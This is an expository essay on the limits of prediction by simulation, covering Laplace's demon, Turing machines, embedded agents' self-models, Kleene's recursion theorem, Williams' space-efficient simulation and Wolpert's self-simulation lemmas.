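# Can a powerful agent predict everything by simulating it, itself included?

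## What it means to predict a system by simulating it

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at a single instant, and can calculate from all of it. He wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902) that to such an intellect "the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers called this intellect Laplace's demon. The idea assumes determinism, the doctrine that the state of the world at one moment, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. If determinism holds, a large enough calculation can in principle derive any future event from the present. Prediction by simulation puts this idea into practice. A computer calculates a system's successive states and reaches the one of interest before the system does.

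Laplace did not say where his intellect is, how long it takes to calculate, or whether anybody hears its answer. He may have had no reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism* suggests that he probably had God in mind, and Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from such an intelligence. But these details matter if the intellect is a physical part of the world it computes. It then has to store its data in matter whose future it must also predict. The world changes while it calculates, and printing or speaking the answer has effects of its own.

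The same entry concludes that no finite intelligence, and not even an infinite one inside the world, could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like ours. That may well be true of the world as a whole, but computing power is only one of several obstacles, and few predictors need to predict the whole world. Most need to know something narrower, such as where a comet will be in April or what a rival machine will do next.

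### Predictors, targets and deadlines

The predictor is the system that makes a prediction, and the target is the system whose behaviour it predicts. A faithful simulation is a computation that reproduces, step by step, every state of the target that affects its later behaviour. A coarse model leaves out some of that detail and predicts only some of the target's features. In everyday speech "simulating" covers both, so people can be said to simulate the world, including themselves, when they plan their day. Most of the problems described below apply to faithful simulation.

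A prediction is a statement about an event that is available before the event happens. A simulation that finishes afterward, even a perfect one, may help explain the event but does not predict it.

Laplace gives a real example of a prediction that had to be finished before the event. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one comet, and announced that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then worked out how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn had disturbed its path. After what Laplace calls immense calculations, he put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759, a forecast that Laplace counts as confirmed. Both men used coarse models. Halley could get a rough date from little more than the interval between visits, and Clairaut added the gravity of two planets. Neither model included the comet's tail. If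 Clairaut had not finished the arithmetic until the summer of 1759, he would have obtained the same date, but too late for it to be useful as a forecast.

### Machines that can run any program

A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without any insight. The standard way to make this precise is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At every step, the internal state and the scanned symbol determine which symbol the machine prints, whether the head moves left, moves right or stays put, and which state the machine enters next. The table of these rules is the machine's program.

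The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* describes a Turing machine with two states. When the machine is in the first state and reads a blank square, it prints 0, moves right and switches to the second state. When it is in the second state and reads a blank square, it prints 1, moves right and switches back. If it starts on an empty tape, it writes 0101 and so on forever.

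A faithful simulation of a Turing machine has to reproduce what Turing, in *On Computable Numbers* (1936), called its "complete configuration": the position of the scanned square, all the symbols on the tape, and the internal state. Together with the machine's rules, these determine everything it will do from then on, so the simulator can ignore other details, such as the colour of the tape. The designer of a digital machine decides which details matter, but researchers have to discover which ones matter in a comet or a brain.

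Turing then showed how to build a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's program on its tape. One region of the tape holds the target machine's rules, and another holds its successive complete configurations. The universal machine checks the rules one at a time until it finds the one that matches the latest configuration. It then marks the symbols that have to change, writes out the next configuration, and begins again. This is a pure case of faithful simulation. Almost every modern computer is also a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

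The universal machine takes many steps to simulate each step of its target, because it has to search, compare, mark and copy. The number of steps a simulator needs for each step of its target is called its slowdown factor. Turing didn't need to consider it, since he wanted to know what machines can compute with unlimited tape and time. But a predictor has limited memory and time. The encyclopedia's entry points out that some functions count as computable even though computing them might need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

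### What a computer can simulate, and what it cannot decide

Comets are not Turing machines, so predicting them by simulation requires a further assumption, that a computer can imitate physical systems in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that the original thesis, which people often cite for this assumption, is about human calculation. It holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a human clerk could do by rote with pencil and paper, which implies nothing about weather or brains.

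The claim about nature is the physical Church-Turing thesis, which the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram proposed independently in 1985. The entry adopts a careful version, in which a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This version allows for approximation because of an objection Deutsch raised. In classical physics a position can be any real number, and a Turing machine, which works in discrete steps on discrete symbols, can't represent most real numbers exactly.

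Whether the thesis is true is an open question, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Genuine randomness in nature, if there is any, might refute it. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate, though nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur physically. In support of the thesis, Robin Gandy argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any deterministic machine with discrete states, provided there are limits on how small that machine's parts can be and how fast its signals can travel. Critics have since described notional machines that his assumptions do not cover. None of this gives much reason to doubt that computers can simulate ordinary engineered devices, and granting the thesis in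 full does not weaken the rest of the argument.

Even if the thesis is true, it helps a predictor less than it may seem, because it sets no time limit. A simulation that takes a century to reproduce one second of the target satisfies it. The extended Church-Turing thesis is a stronger claim that does concern speed: if some device solves a problem in time T, a Turing machine can solve it in time T raised to some fixed power. Quantum computers may refute this. But even if it is true and the power is only two, simulating a process of a million steps could take a trillion steps. Computer scientists would count that as efficient, but it is too slow for a forecaster whose machine runs at the target's own pace.

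Simulation also cannot settle some questions, however much time it has. The halting problem is to decide, for any Turing machine and any input, whether the machine will ever stop. No Turing machine can give the right answer in every case. (The problem is usually attributed to Turing, but it originated with the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s.) If the target stops, a faithful simulation will eventually show that it does. But while the simulation is still running, we can't tell from it whether the target will stop later or never.

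So it matters whether a question specifies a time. Anyone can find out what will be on the tape after a thousand steps by running a thousand steps. But whether the machine will ever stop may be beyond any general method, even though each step is easy to simulate. Running the steps faster, at any finite speed, does not help. One would need something like the accelerating Turing machine, an imaginary device that does each step in half the time of the one before and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time.

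### A fast computer and a three-lamp box

In a small enough system, prediction works as Laplace would have wished. A sealed box, unaffected by anything outside it, holds three lamps in a row, each on (1) or off (0). Once a second, all three lamps update together. The left lamp takes the middle lamp's previous value, and the middle lamp takes the right lamp's previous value. The right lamp turns on if exactly one of the left and middle lamps was on before, and otherwise turns off. The lamps start at 001, and the task is to predict what they will show after ten seconds.

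The computer beside it performs a billion steps a second and spends a thousand of them on each change of the lamps, so its slowdown factor is 1,000. It needs a millionth of a second for each simulated change, and it runs through this sequence:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 | 111 | 110 | 100 | 001 | 010 | 101 | 011 |

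The answer is 011, and the calculation takes ten millionths of a second, but somebody must first read the lamps and enter the rule. If that takes four seconds, the computer's results for the first four changes are correct but come too late to be predictions. Its results from the fifth change onward are predictions.

More generally, suppose the target changes q times a second, the computer takes p steps a second with slowdown factor s, and the preparation lasts d seconds. The target makes its nth change after n/q seconds, and the computer has the result after d + ns/p seconds. The result can come first only if s is smaller than p/q. In that case, the preparation time only stops the computer from predicting the nearest events, and its lead grows the further ahead it predicts. If s is larger than p/q, the computer falls further behind with each change. Here p/q is a billion and s is a thousand,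 so p/q is a million times s.

We can also model the box coarsely. All three lamps can be off only if all three were off a second earlier, so a box that starts with a lamp on will never go dark. We can work this out without simulating the box, but we can't tell from it which lamps will be on. The prediction holds for all future time. We can make it because the box has just eight states and must soon repeat itself, whereas a Turing machine can keep using fresh tape and never repeat.

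### Changing one condition at a time

The example was set up to make prediction easy. The box is much smaller and slower than the computer, receives nothing from it, is a separate object, and has a state that anyone can read exactly. Removing each of these advantages on its own creates a different difficulty.

- Give the box as many lamps as the computer has bits of memory, and a record of the lamps fills the memory, with no room for the program that is supposed to update it.
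- Let the lamps change a billion times a second, and by the time the computer has worked out the tenth change the box has made ten thousand.
- Run a wire from the computer's output into the box, so that the left lamp always does the opposite of the forecast, and the box becomes a contrarian, the sort of device that Jenann Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, sets against Laplace's intellect: no forecast of that lamp can come true once the box has received it.
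- Make the computer its own target, and the simulation has to include the computer running the simulation, so that any gain in the predictor's speed is a gain in the target's speed as well.
- Let somebody misread the starting lamps as 000, and the computer will forecast permanent darkness, while in a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow quickly, a far slighter misreading can spoil the forecast.

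Each case needs its own remedy. More memory would make room to simulate the big box, but it wouldn't correct a misread lamp. A computer more than a thousand times faster would overtake the quick box, but its prediction of the contrarian would still be wrong, even though it came sooner. Cutting the wire fixes the contrarian case without new hardware.

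## Can an agent hold a complete model of itself and its world?

The simplest objection to prediction by simulation is that the simulator is too small. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He is outside the game, affects it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Demski and Garrabrant argue that because she is part of that world, she must be smaller than it and so can't store an accurate, detailed model of it. The model would also have to include Emmy in every detail, and a full model of Emmy would be as big as Emmy.

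This matters for standard theories of learning, in which a Bayesian reasoner starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules out the ones its observations contradict. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI starts with every world a computer could generate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it can't be part of any of those worlds. On this view, Emmy can't store even one correct hypothesis to start from.

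That last claim is too strong. A simple count shows that Emmy can't have a separate state of mind for every state the world might be in, but in some worlds she can still store a correct description of the world's actual state.

### Counting states

The counting argument needs four premises.

1. The agent is a physical part of the world, so a state of the world consists of a state of the agent plus a state of everything else.
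2. The agent has A possible states, everything else has E possible states, E is greater than 1, and every combination can occur. The world therefore has A × E possible states.
3. The agent's state at a given moment fixes everything it holds in memory at that moment.
4. A complete model requires a different agent state for every world state.

Since A × E is larger than A, at least two world states must share an agent state, and the agent cannot use its memory to distinguish them. So no agent that satisfies the first three premises can have a model as complete as the fourth requires.

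Take a world of three bits in which the agent is the first two. The agent has four possible states and the world has eight:

| Agent's bits | Possible states of the whole world |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 |

If the agent's bits are 01, the world may be 010 or 011, and no encoding lets the agent tell which. Extra memory doesn't help, because a third bit gives the agent eight states but also gives the world sixteen. The agent could instead absorb the one bit outside it. E would then be 1 and the argument would no longer apply, but nothing would be left outside for the agent to know about.

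Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved a theorem to the same effect that covers real physics as well as toy worlds. An observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states, though it may be able to distinguish some of them. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, and whether it develops deterministically or partly by chance.

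Breuer drew the corollary that, in quantum mechanics, an observer can't measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations between itself and something outside it. In a later paper, *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), he argued that for the same reason a measuring apparatus might systematically mistake the combined quantum state of itself and the thing it measures for a different state.

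In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) describe a world that is itself a universal machine. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so a pattern can be an agent. The agent occupies finitely many cells, which limits its number of internal states and therefore its capacity. However large it is, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it can't produce, while the grid around it has no limit. They conclude that an agent in such a world should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed model, at least if it pursues the goal they define, which rewards behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

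### A correct description can be smaller than the world

One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the forum version of Demski and Garrabrant's chapter on this problem, doubted that an exact model is impossible and could not tell what assumptions the claim required. The doubt is reasonable because two of the four premises can be false.

Premise 2 requires every combination of agent and surroundings to be possible. Suppose a wire keeps the agent's first bit equal to the bit outside it. Then only four world states can occur, 000, 010, 101 and 111, and each has a different agent state. Breuer's theorem can't apply to this world either, because it needs at least two possible states that agree about the observer and differ elsewhere. Any memory that reliably tracks something outside works like the wire. But the agent has used half its memory to track one outside bit, and a real agent's surroundings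 have far more bits than it does. The counting argument fails completely only if the laws or history of the world leave no more possible world states than the agent has states.

Premise 4 is the weaker one because it requires a model that would be right whatever state the world were in, while an agent only has to deal with one world. For example, in a world of a million bits, the agent could be the first thousand, and the other 999,000 could alternate between 0 and 1. An instruction to write "01" 499,500 times would describe everything outside the agent, and it should fit easily into a thousand bits.

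Hardly any arrangement of the outside bits can be described by instructions of up to a thousand bits, because there are fewer than 2^1001 such instructions and 2^999,000 possible arrangements. Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* pointed out that people still compress files every day, because real data has a lot of structure, whereas most strings of bits look like white noise. Whether the universe as a whole has a short exact description is a question for physics that this counting argument can't settle.

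Later in the same work, Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than the world might still hold the right model of it. The agent would have the true physics and the starting conditions but could work out their consequences only very approximately. Emmy would then have the correct hypothesis and still not know what will happen on Thursday. They call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty.

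She also might not know that it is correct. The thousand-bit agent could contain the same instruction in any of the 2^999,000 possible worlds, but it is true in only one of them. So the count limits what the agent can establish from its memory alone, not what its memory can correctly describe.

An agent can act well without distinguishing all those states. A third commenter thought it had to distinguish them, and cited the Conant–Ashby theorem, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". He took this to mean that an agent whose model doesn't match the world state for state will choose worse actions. That would follow if every difference between world states called for a different action, but most don't. A thermostat can do its job with one bit, for whether the room is too cold.

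### Programs that contain their own text

The description of the alternating world is still incomplete because it leaves out the agent, whose thousand bits hold the instruction and so don't alternate. Including those bits seems to start an infinite regress, because the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on.

It isn't one, because a text can produce a copy of itself without having a complete copy inside it. Consider this instruction:

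> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction writes out that same instruction. The quoted phrase is only about half of the text, but copying it once without quotation marks and then once with them produces the whole. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine.

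In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a far more general result, his second recursion theorem. In the form that Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, gives it, the theorem starts from any program p that takes two inputs. There is then a program p\* that takes one input, such that for every input d,

p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

Running p\* on d gives the same result as running p on both d and the full text of p\*. So a programmer can write a program as though it had access to its own text, and the theorem guarantees that a version with that access exists.

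The proof uses a specialiser s, a program that takes a two-input program q and a value v and returns a one-input program with v built in as the first input. Running s(q, v) on d therefore gives q(v, d).

1. Write a program r that takes inputs q and d, calculates s(q, q), and then runs p on s(q, q) and d.
2. Let p\* be s(r, r), which is r with its own text built in.
3. Running p\* on d is then the same as running r on r and d. By the definition of r, this gives p(s(r, r), d), and s(r, r) is p\*.

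If p just returns its first input, p\* is a quine. Jones also describes a p\* that prints 1 when its input is its own text and 0 otherwise.

For the alternating world, let p print its first input and then alternate 0 and 1 until it has printed a million bits. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program p\* that prints its own text followed by the alternating bits. If that text is a thousand bits long and those are the agent's thousand bits, the agent contains a complete and correct description of a world a thousand times its size, including itself.

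But this describes the world before p\* starts to run. A quine can reproduce its own text only because that text stays fixed while it runs, whereas a program's state changes at every step. A record of the program's complete configuration would fill the computer's memory and leave no room for the program, just as a record of the box with as many lamps as the computer has bits would. Writing the record would also change the memory it was supposed to describe.

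A program can use its own text to calculate its later states, but this takes time, and a lemma of David Wolpert's implies that a computer simulating itself finishes too late for the result to be a prediction. Self-interpretation can also be very slow. Jones reports that when Amtoft and colleagues used Kleene's construction to calculate the product of the numbers from 1 to n, the program ended up running interpreters nested n levels deep. Its running time grew exponentially with n, when one would expect it to grow in proportion. They fixed this by adding a symbol to the language that stands for the text of the running program, which the interpreter already has. An agent that needs only a rough model of itself can avoid most of this computation.

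### How complex a general predictor has to be

So far, the agent has started with the right description. An agent that must learn about its world from observation needs a more general method, and more general methods do have to be larger. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how much larger.

In Legg's setting, some program generates an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes a mistake. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and he measures a predictor's complexity the same way.

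On these definitions a predictor can be much simpler than its target. Take a random string of a billion bits and follow it with zeros forever. The complexity of this sequence is about a billion bits, yet a program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the billionth symbol. (It will get about half of the first billion wrong, but Legg's definition forgives that.)

However, for every predictor there is a sequence on which it is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far, writing down the opposite of its guess, and repeating. This program is the predictor's own program with a few instructions added, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that, so the predictor's own complexity must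 be about n bits or more. Random guessing doesn't avoid this, because the program can estimate the predictor's probabilities and choose the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

A predictor of about n bits is also enough to learn to predict any endless sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate. Legg's predictor stores a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits generate endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have produced one symbol more than the predictor has seen. It then picks one whose output matches the sequence so far and predicts that program's next symbol. If n is a million, h takes at most about 1,000,041 bits to encode, and the predictor's instructions add a number of bits that doesn't depend on n.

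This is a better version of the size objection than the one about Emmy. An agent can't be sure of learning every target more complex than itself, even with unlimited time and data, but it can predict those that happen to have a pattern it is suited to find. The result is about program length, though, and doesn't settle how much working memory a simulation needs.

### Simulating a target with less memory than it uses

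*Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that, for a large class of computations, a simulator can use less working memory than its target. If a Turing machine with several tapes runs for t steps, another machine can compute its answer with memory proportional to √(t log t). Williams calls the result very surprising. A faithful simulator has to keep track of its target's state, so one would expect it to need at least as much memory as the target.

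A target that runs for a trillion steps could fill up to a trillion squares on each of its tapes. With base-2 logarithms and constant factors ignored, √(t log t) is about 6.3 million, roughly 158,000 times smaller. The best earlier method for machines of this kind, which was fifty years old, needed memory proportional to t/log t, or about 25 billion squares here.

The simulation saves memory by recalculating results instead of storing them. Williams divides the target's run into blocks of b steps. A tape head can't move more than b squares in b steps, so each block involves only a few short stretches of tape. The result of the last block therefore depends on the results of a handful of earlier blocks, which depend on earlier blocks in turn, back to the start. This gives a tree of up to about t/b levels. If the simulator kept an unfinished result of length b at every level, it would need about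 t squares and save nothing. An algebraic procedure that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024 avoids this by using the same stretch of memory for every level and adding only about log b squares for each one. The total is then about b + (t/b) log b, which Williams minimizes by setting b to √(t log t). In the example, that means about 158,000 blocks of 6.3 million steps each.

The simulator starts without information about which stretches of tape the heads will visit, so it tries every possible pattern of movement between stretches. A wrong pattern produces a failure signal at the top of the tree, and the simulator moves on to the next one.

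The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, although a forecaster who wants the whole final state could ask about it one bit at a time. Its memory bound covers only working memory, so the simulator must be able to reread the target's starting input at any time. If the target's starting state can't be compressed, all of it still has to be stored somewhere.

The bound also depends on the shape of the target's memory. For machines whose tapes are d-dimensional grids, Williams gets a weaker bound, (t log t) raised to the power 1 − 1/(d + 1). In three dimensions, simulating a trillion steps would take about 16 billion squares. When he published the result, he did not know how to extend it to all random-access machines, which can jump to any address in memory as ordinary computers do. It does cover random-access machines if the simulator can calculate in advance, using little memory, which addresses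 they will use.

The simulation takes far longer than the target's own run. At each node of the tree, the Cook–Mertz procedure does a calculation that takes time exponential in b. With b at 6.3 million, and again ignoring constants, the number of steps is 2 to the power of 6.3 million, which has about 1.9 million digits. A target that performs a billion steps a second would finish its whole run in about seventeen minutes.

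## A computer that simulates itself finishes too late to predict

A simulator that is short of memory can often make up for it by taking longer. Taking longer doesn't help a computer predict itself, because it keeps running for as long as the simulation does. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) studies the idea that our universe is a program on a computer belonging to more advanced beings. He proves that this computer could be part of the universe it simulates, but that it would finish describing any moment only after that moment had passed. The journal version came out in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis*.

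### A universe with a computer in it

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which is everything else. Time passes in steps, one for each step of the computer. The environment has a finite number of possible states. The computer's memory is a finite string of bits that can always grow. The laws are deterministic, so the environment's starting state w and the computer's starting contents n determine the state of both after t steps, which Wolpert writes as g(t, w, n). "Universe" can also mean an isolated part of one, or a simplified description of such a part. A laptop in a sealed room would count if its memory never ran out.

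He assumes that g is computable, meaning that some Turing machine, given t, w and n, works out the state after t steps and then stops. This is the physical Church-Turing thesis applied to a single universe. He also assumes that the computer is universal, so that for any program and input, some starting state of the universe leads the computer to run that program on that input. Self-simulation requires a stricter form of this second assumption, in which the computer starts with only the program and reads in the state of its environment afterward. He claims only that certain things are logically possible in a universe that satisfies these assumptions, not that ours does.

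His definition of simulation is also strict. The computer's memory must end up containing only a complete description of the target's state at time t. The computer must then halt, so that the description stays there.

### Writing a program that takes itself into account

Suppose the computer has to calculate the state of its whole universe at step t. It must start from the state at step 0, which includes its own program, so the programmer seems to need the finished program before writing it. In Wolpert's equations, the computer's starting contents appear on both sides, and it isn't obvious that the equations have a solution.

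A universal machine can simulate itself if its input contains a description of the machine and an input for the simulated copy. For the copy to do what the real machine is doing, it needs the same input as the real machine, so its input must also contain a description and a further input, and so on. Wolpert points out that the full input would have to be infinitely long. With a finite input, the machine only calculates what it would have done with a different input.

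Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to use its own text, avoids this problem. For a fixed t, let p be a program that takes a text n and an environment state w and calculates g(t, w, n). By the theorem, there is a program p\* such that, for every w,

p\*(w) = p(p\*, w) = g(t, w, p\*).

Suppose the computer starts with p\* and reads w. It then calculates the state of its own universe after t steps, because that universe's environment started in state w and its computer started with p\*.

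Wolpert calls this result the self-simulation lemma. Under his assumptions, for every t there is a starting program that guarantees the computer will halt with the full state of the universe at step t in its memory, including the computer's own state at that step. The program works whatever state the environment starts in.

The value of t is part of the program, so a different t requires a different program, which slightly changes the universe the computer has to simulate. Another program can construct p\* from t and the laws, and this construction always finishes. But the lemma puts no limit on how long p\* takes to run.

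### Why the full answer comes late

Wolpert's second result, which we can call the delay lemma, is that the computer always finishes its description of the universe at step t only after step t has passed. Suppose it finished by step t. It would then have halted, so at step t its memory would contain only the description. But a full description of the universe at step t has to include everything in that memory, plus the state of the environment. The description would therefore have to be longer than itself, which is impossible.

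For example, suppose that at step t the memory contains 20 bits and the environment is the box with three lamps. Describing the state of both takes at least 23 bits, so the 20 bits in memory can't hold that description. If the memory has grown by a later step, it can hold a description of the 20 bits it contained at step t.

(In writing out the proof, Wolpert uses one symbol for both the starting program and the contents of the memory at step t. The argument doesn't require the two to be the same.)

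This proof holds however fast the computer is and whatever method it uses, so better hardware and clever shortcuts can't get around it. But the environment must have at least two possible states. With only one, the environment adds nothing to describe, and the computer's memory is trivially a description of the whole universe.

The requirement that the answer stay in memory matters more. Suppose a laptop beside the three-lamp box works out the lamps' state an hour ahead and stores the forecast "In one hour the lamps will show 101 and this memory will be blank." It then wipes its memory shortly before the hour is up. The forecast was complete, correct and made in advance, so a computer can predict its own full state if it makes that state simple enough. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the laptop didn't keep its answer and so hasn't simulated its universe under Wolpert's definition.

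The proof also requires the description to be strictly longer than the memory contents it describes. Wolpert states only that his encoding never gets shorter when it has more to encode, which is slightly too weak, though any encoding that writes out both parts will do. The lemma covers only descriptions written out in full, so a computer that could answer with a program instead might escape the proof. Wolpert considers a short program that stands for an endlessly nested description, and replies that no decoder could finish unpacking it. His reply doesn't cover a program that prints the environment's state at step t and then its own text, once. Such a program exists by Kleene's theorem, and a halted computer that contained it at step t would contain a finite, correct description of everything.

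Wolpert also leaves open how long the delay has to be, or how small the ratio of the finishing time to t can get. The program for a later t might even finish sooner than the program for an earlier one, as long as each finishes after its own t.

### Copies within copies

Self-simulation seems to involve an infinite regress. The simulated universe contains a computer running the same simulation, which contains another computer running it, and so on. If the real computer had to complete all these simulations, it would never halt.

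A computer that simulates itself doesn't have to contain an endless series of copies, because each copy lags behind the computer that contains it. Suppose the computer simulates its universe step by step, taking 10 steps to simulate each one, and ignore the time it needs to read in its data. When the real computer reaches step 1,000, its copy is at step 100, the copy inside that one is at step 10, and the next is at step 1. This last copy has not yet simulated a single step, so it contains no further copy.

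| Real computer | First copy | Second copy | Third copy | Fourth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | not started | not started | not started |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | not started | not started |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 | not started |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

There is one more copy each time the number of steps grows tenfold, so at step one billion there are still only nine. The regress would be infinite only if the slowdown factor were 1. All the copies would then be at step 1,000 together, and a finite memory would have to hold infinitely many of them. (Two agents that simulate each other face a separate version of this problem.)

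Extra speed doesn't close the gap, because a faster computer also has more steps to simulate for each second of its own run. The computer in the example spends its first second simulating the first tenth of a second of its run, whether it runs at a thousand steps a second or a million.

Some opponents of the simulation hypothesis argue that each simulated level must be computationally weaker than the one above it, so the series must end at a level too weak to simulate anything. Wolpert replies that self-simulation disproves this, since the simulated computer is the same as the real one. He is right if computational power means what a machine could compute given unlimited time. But each copy in the table has completed only a tenth as many steps as the one above it, so at any moment the series does end with a copy that hasn't simulated anything yet.

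### Computers that copy the answer or wait for it

Wolpert describes some ways of satisfying his definition that he regards as cheating. In the worst case, the computer's memory stays blank through step t, and the computer then copies the state of the environment. Since the computer was blank at step t, the environment's state was all there was to describe, so the copy is a complete and correct description of the universe at that step. But the computer has only recorded the world and hasn't calculated anything.

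To exclude this, Wolpert adds a condition he calls shielding. From some early step onward, what happens in the computer must not depend on the environment. The computer can read in the starting data before that step, but it must then compute the rest without further input. Wolpert combines shielding with the requirement that the same laws apply at every step.

A shielded computer can still simplify its task by idling, which Wolpert calls a milder kind of cheating. Suppose it reads in the environment's starting state and the number t, then just counts up to t. Its own state at step t is easy to write down because only the counter in its memory has changed. It keeps what is already in memory, adds a record of its internal state at step t, makes a second copy of the environment's starting state, and calculates from this copy what the environment was like at step t. Its memory now contains a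 full description of the universe at step t, and only the environment's part required a real calculation.

He then gets rid of the idling by having the computer repeat the procedure over and over, each time describing the universe as it was when the previous round ended. Suppose it finishes reading in its data at step 100, completes its first calculation at step 300 and its second at step 700. Its memory then develops like this:

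| Step | Contents of the memory | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The environment at step 0 | The environment's starting state |
| 300 | The same, plus the computer's internal state and the environment at step 100 | The whole universe at step 100 |
| 700 | All of that, plus the computer's internal state and the environment at step 300 | The whole universe at step 300 |

Wolpert calls this nested self-simulation. The computer is shielded and never stops working, and it produces full descriptions of the universe in the right order. But it never recalculates its own steps. It erases nothing, so its memory already holds a record of its past, and it only has to calculate the environment. Each description is out of date by the time it is complete, by 200 steps in the second row and 400 in the third. The computer skips every moment between these checkpoints.

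### What a self-simulating computer can still foresee

The delay lemma applies only to descriptions that include the whole computer. If the computer describes just the environment, the contradiction does not arise, and the answer can come early, as it did for the three lamps.

A computer can also predict particular facts about itself. If it runs on a fixed timetable, it can report at noon that it will shut down at six, without calculating everything that will happen in its memory before then. The lemma doesn't guarantee that a given fact has such a shortcut. If there isn't one, and the computer has to go through its own steps one by one, it will finish too late for the same reason as the copies in the table.

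Wolpert's example of a self-simulating laptop also needs a memory that somebody can extend by any finite amount, any number of times. A laptop with fixed memory doesn't meet his assumptions, and could at best describe moments when it was using only part of that memory. Wolpert points out that self-simulation for one particular time t doesn't require a universal computer, only one that can run the program needed for that t.

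No program can examine the laws of any universe and always decide correctly whether that universe can simulate itself. Nor can a program always identify the universes that can simulate themselves up to some step k but fail for some later step. Wolpert shows this with Rice's theorem, by which no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. He allows the environment infinitely many states for this part of the argument.

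It isn't clear how much of this carries over to quantum physics. Wolpert works with deterministic laws and discrete states. He asks whether the no-cloning theorem, which rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, would make quantum self-simulation impossible.

### The claim that physics is not computable

Neither lemma would apply to our universe if no Turing machine could calculate the universe's behavior. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) claim in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that none can. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, a list of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Even space and time would have to follow from these axioms.

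They then apply theorems from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own statements. Gregory Chaitin proved a limit on what it can establish about complexity. Faizal and his co-authors conclude that no algorithm can establish some true physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They add to the theory an external "truth predicate" that certifies such facts without an algorithm. They argue that because every simulation is an algorithm, our universe is "definitely not a simulation".

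They also rely on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can recognise truths that no formal system can prove. They cite problems in physics that no algorithm can solve in every case, such as whether a given system of many particles will settle into thermal equilibrium.

If they were right, a predictor would be worse off than under the delay lemma, because no ordinary computer, inside the universe or outside it, could simulate the universe faithfully, even with unlimited time.

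But Faizal and colleagues confuse what a theory can prove with what a computer can calculate. Redden, an independent author, makes this objection in a short note, *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), using Conway's Game of Life. As with the halting problem, no general method can decide whether a pattern will ever settle down, yet a computer can always calculate the next generation. To rule out simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that getting from one state of nature to the next requires solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does. The same objection applies to thermal equilibrium, because whether a system reaches it is also a question about where the system eventually ends up.

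*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) makes the related point that any statement one theory can't prove is provable in some other theory. Gödel's result therefore doesn't prevent physicists from finding axioms for a particular physical theory that are strong enough to prove the theorems they need. The new theory will have its own unprovable statements, but those may have no bearing on physics.

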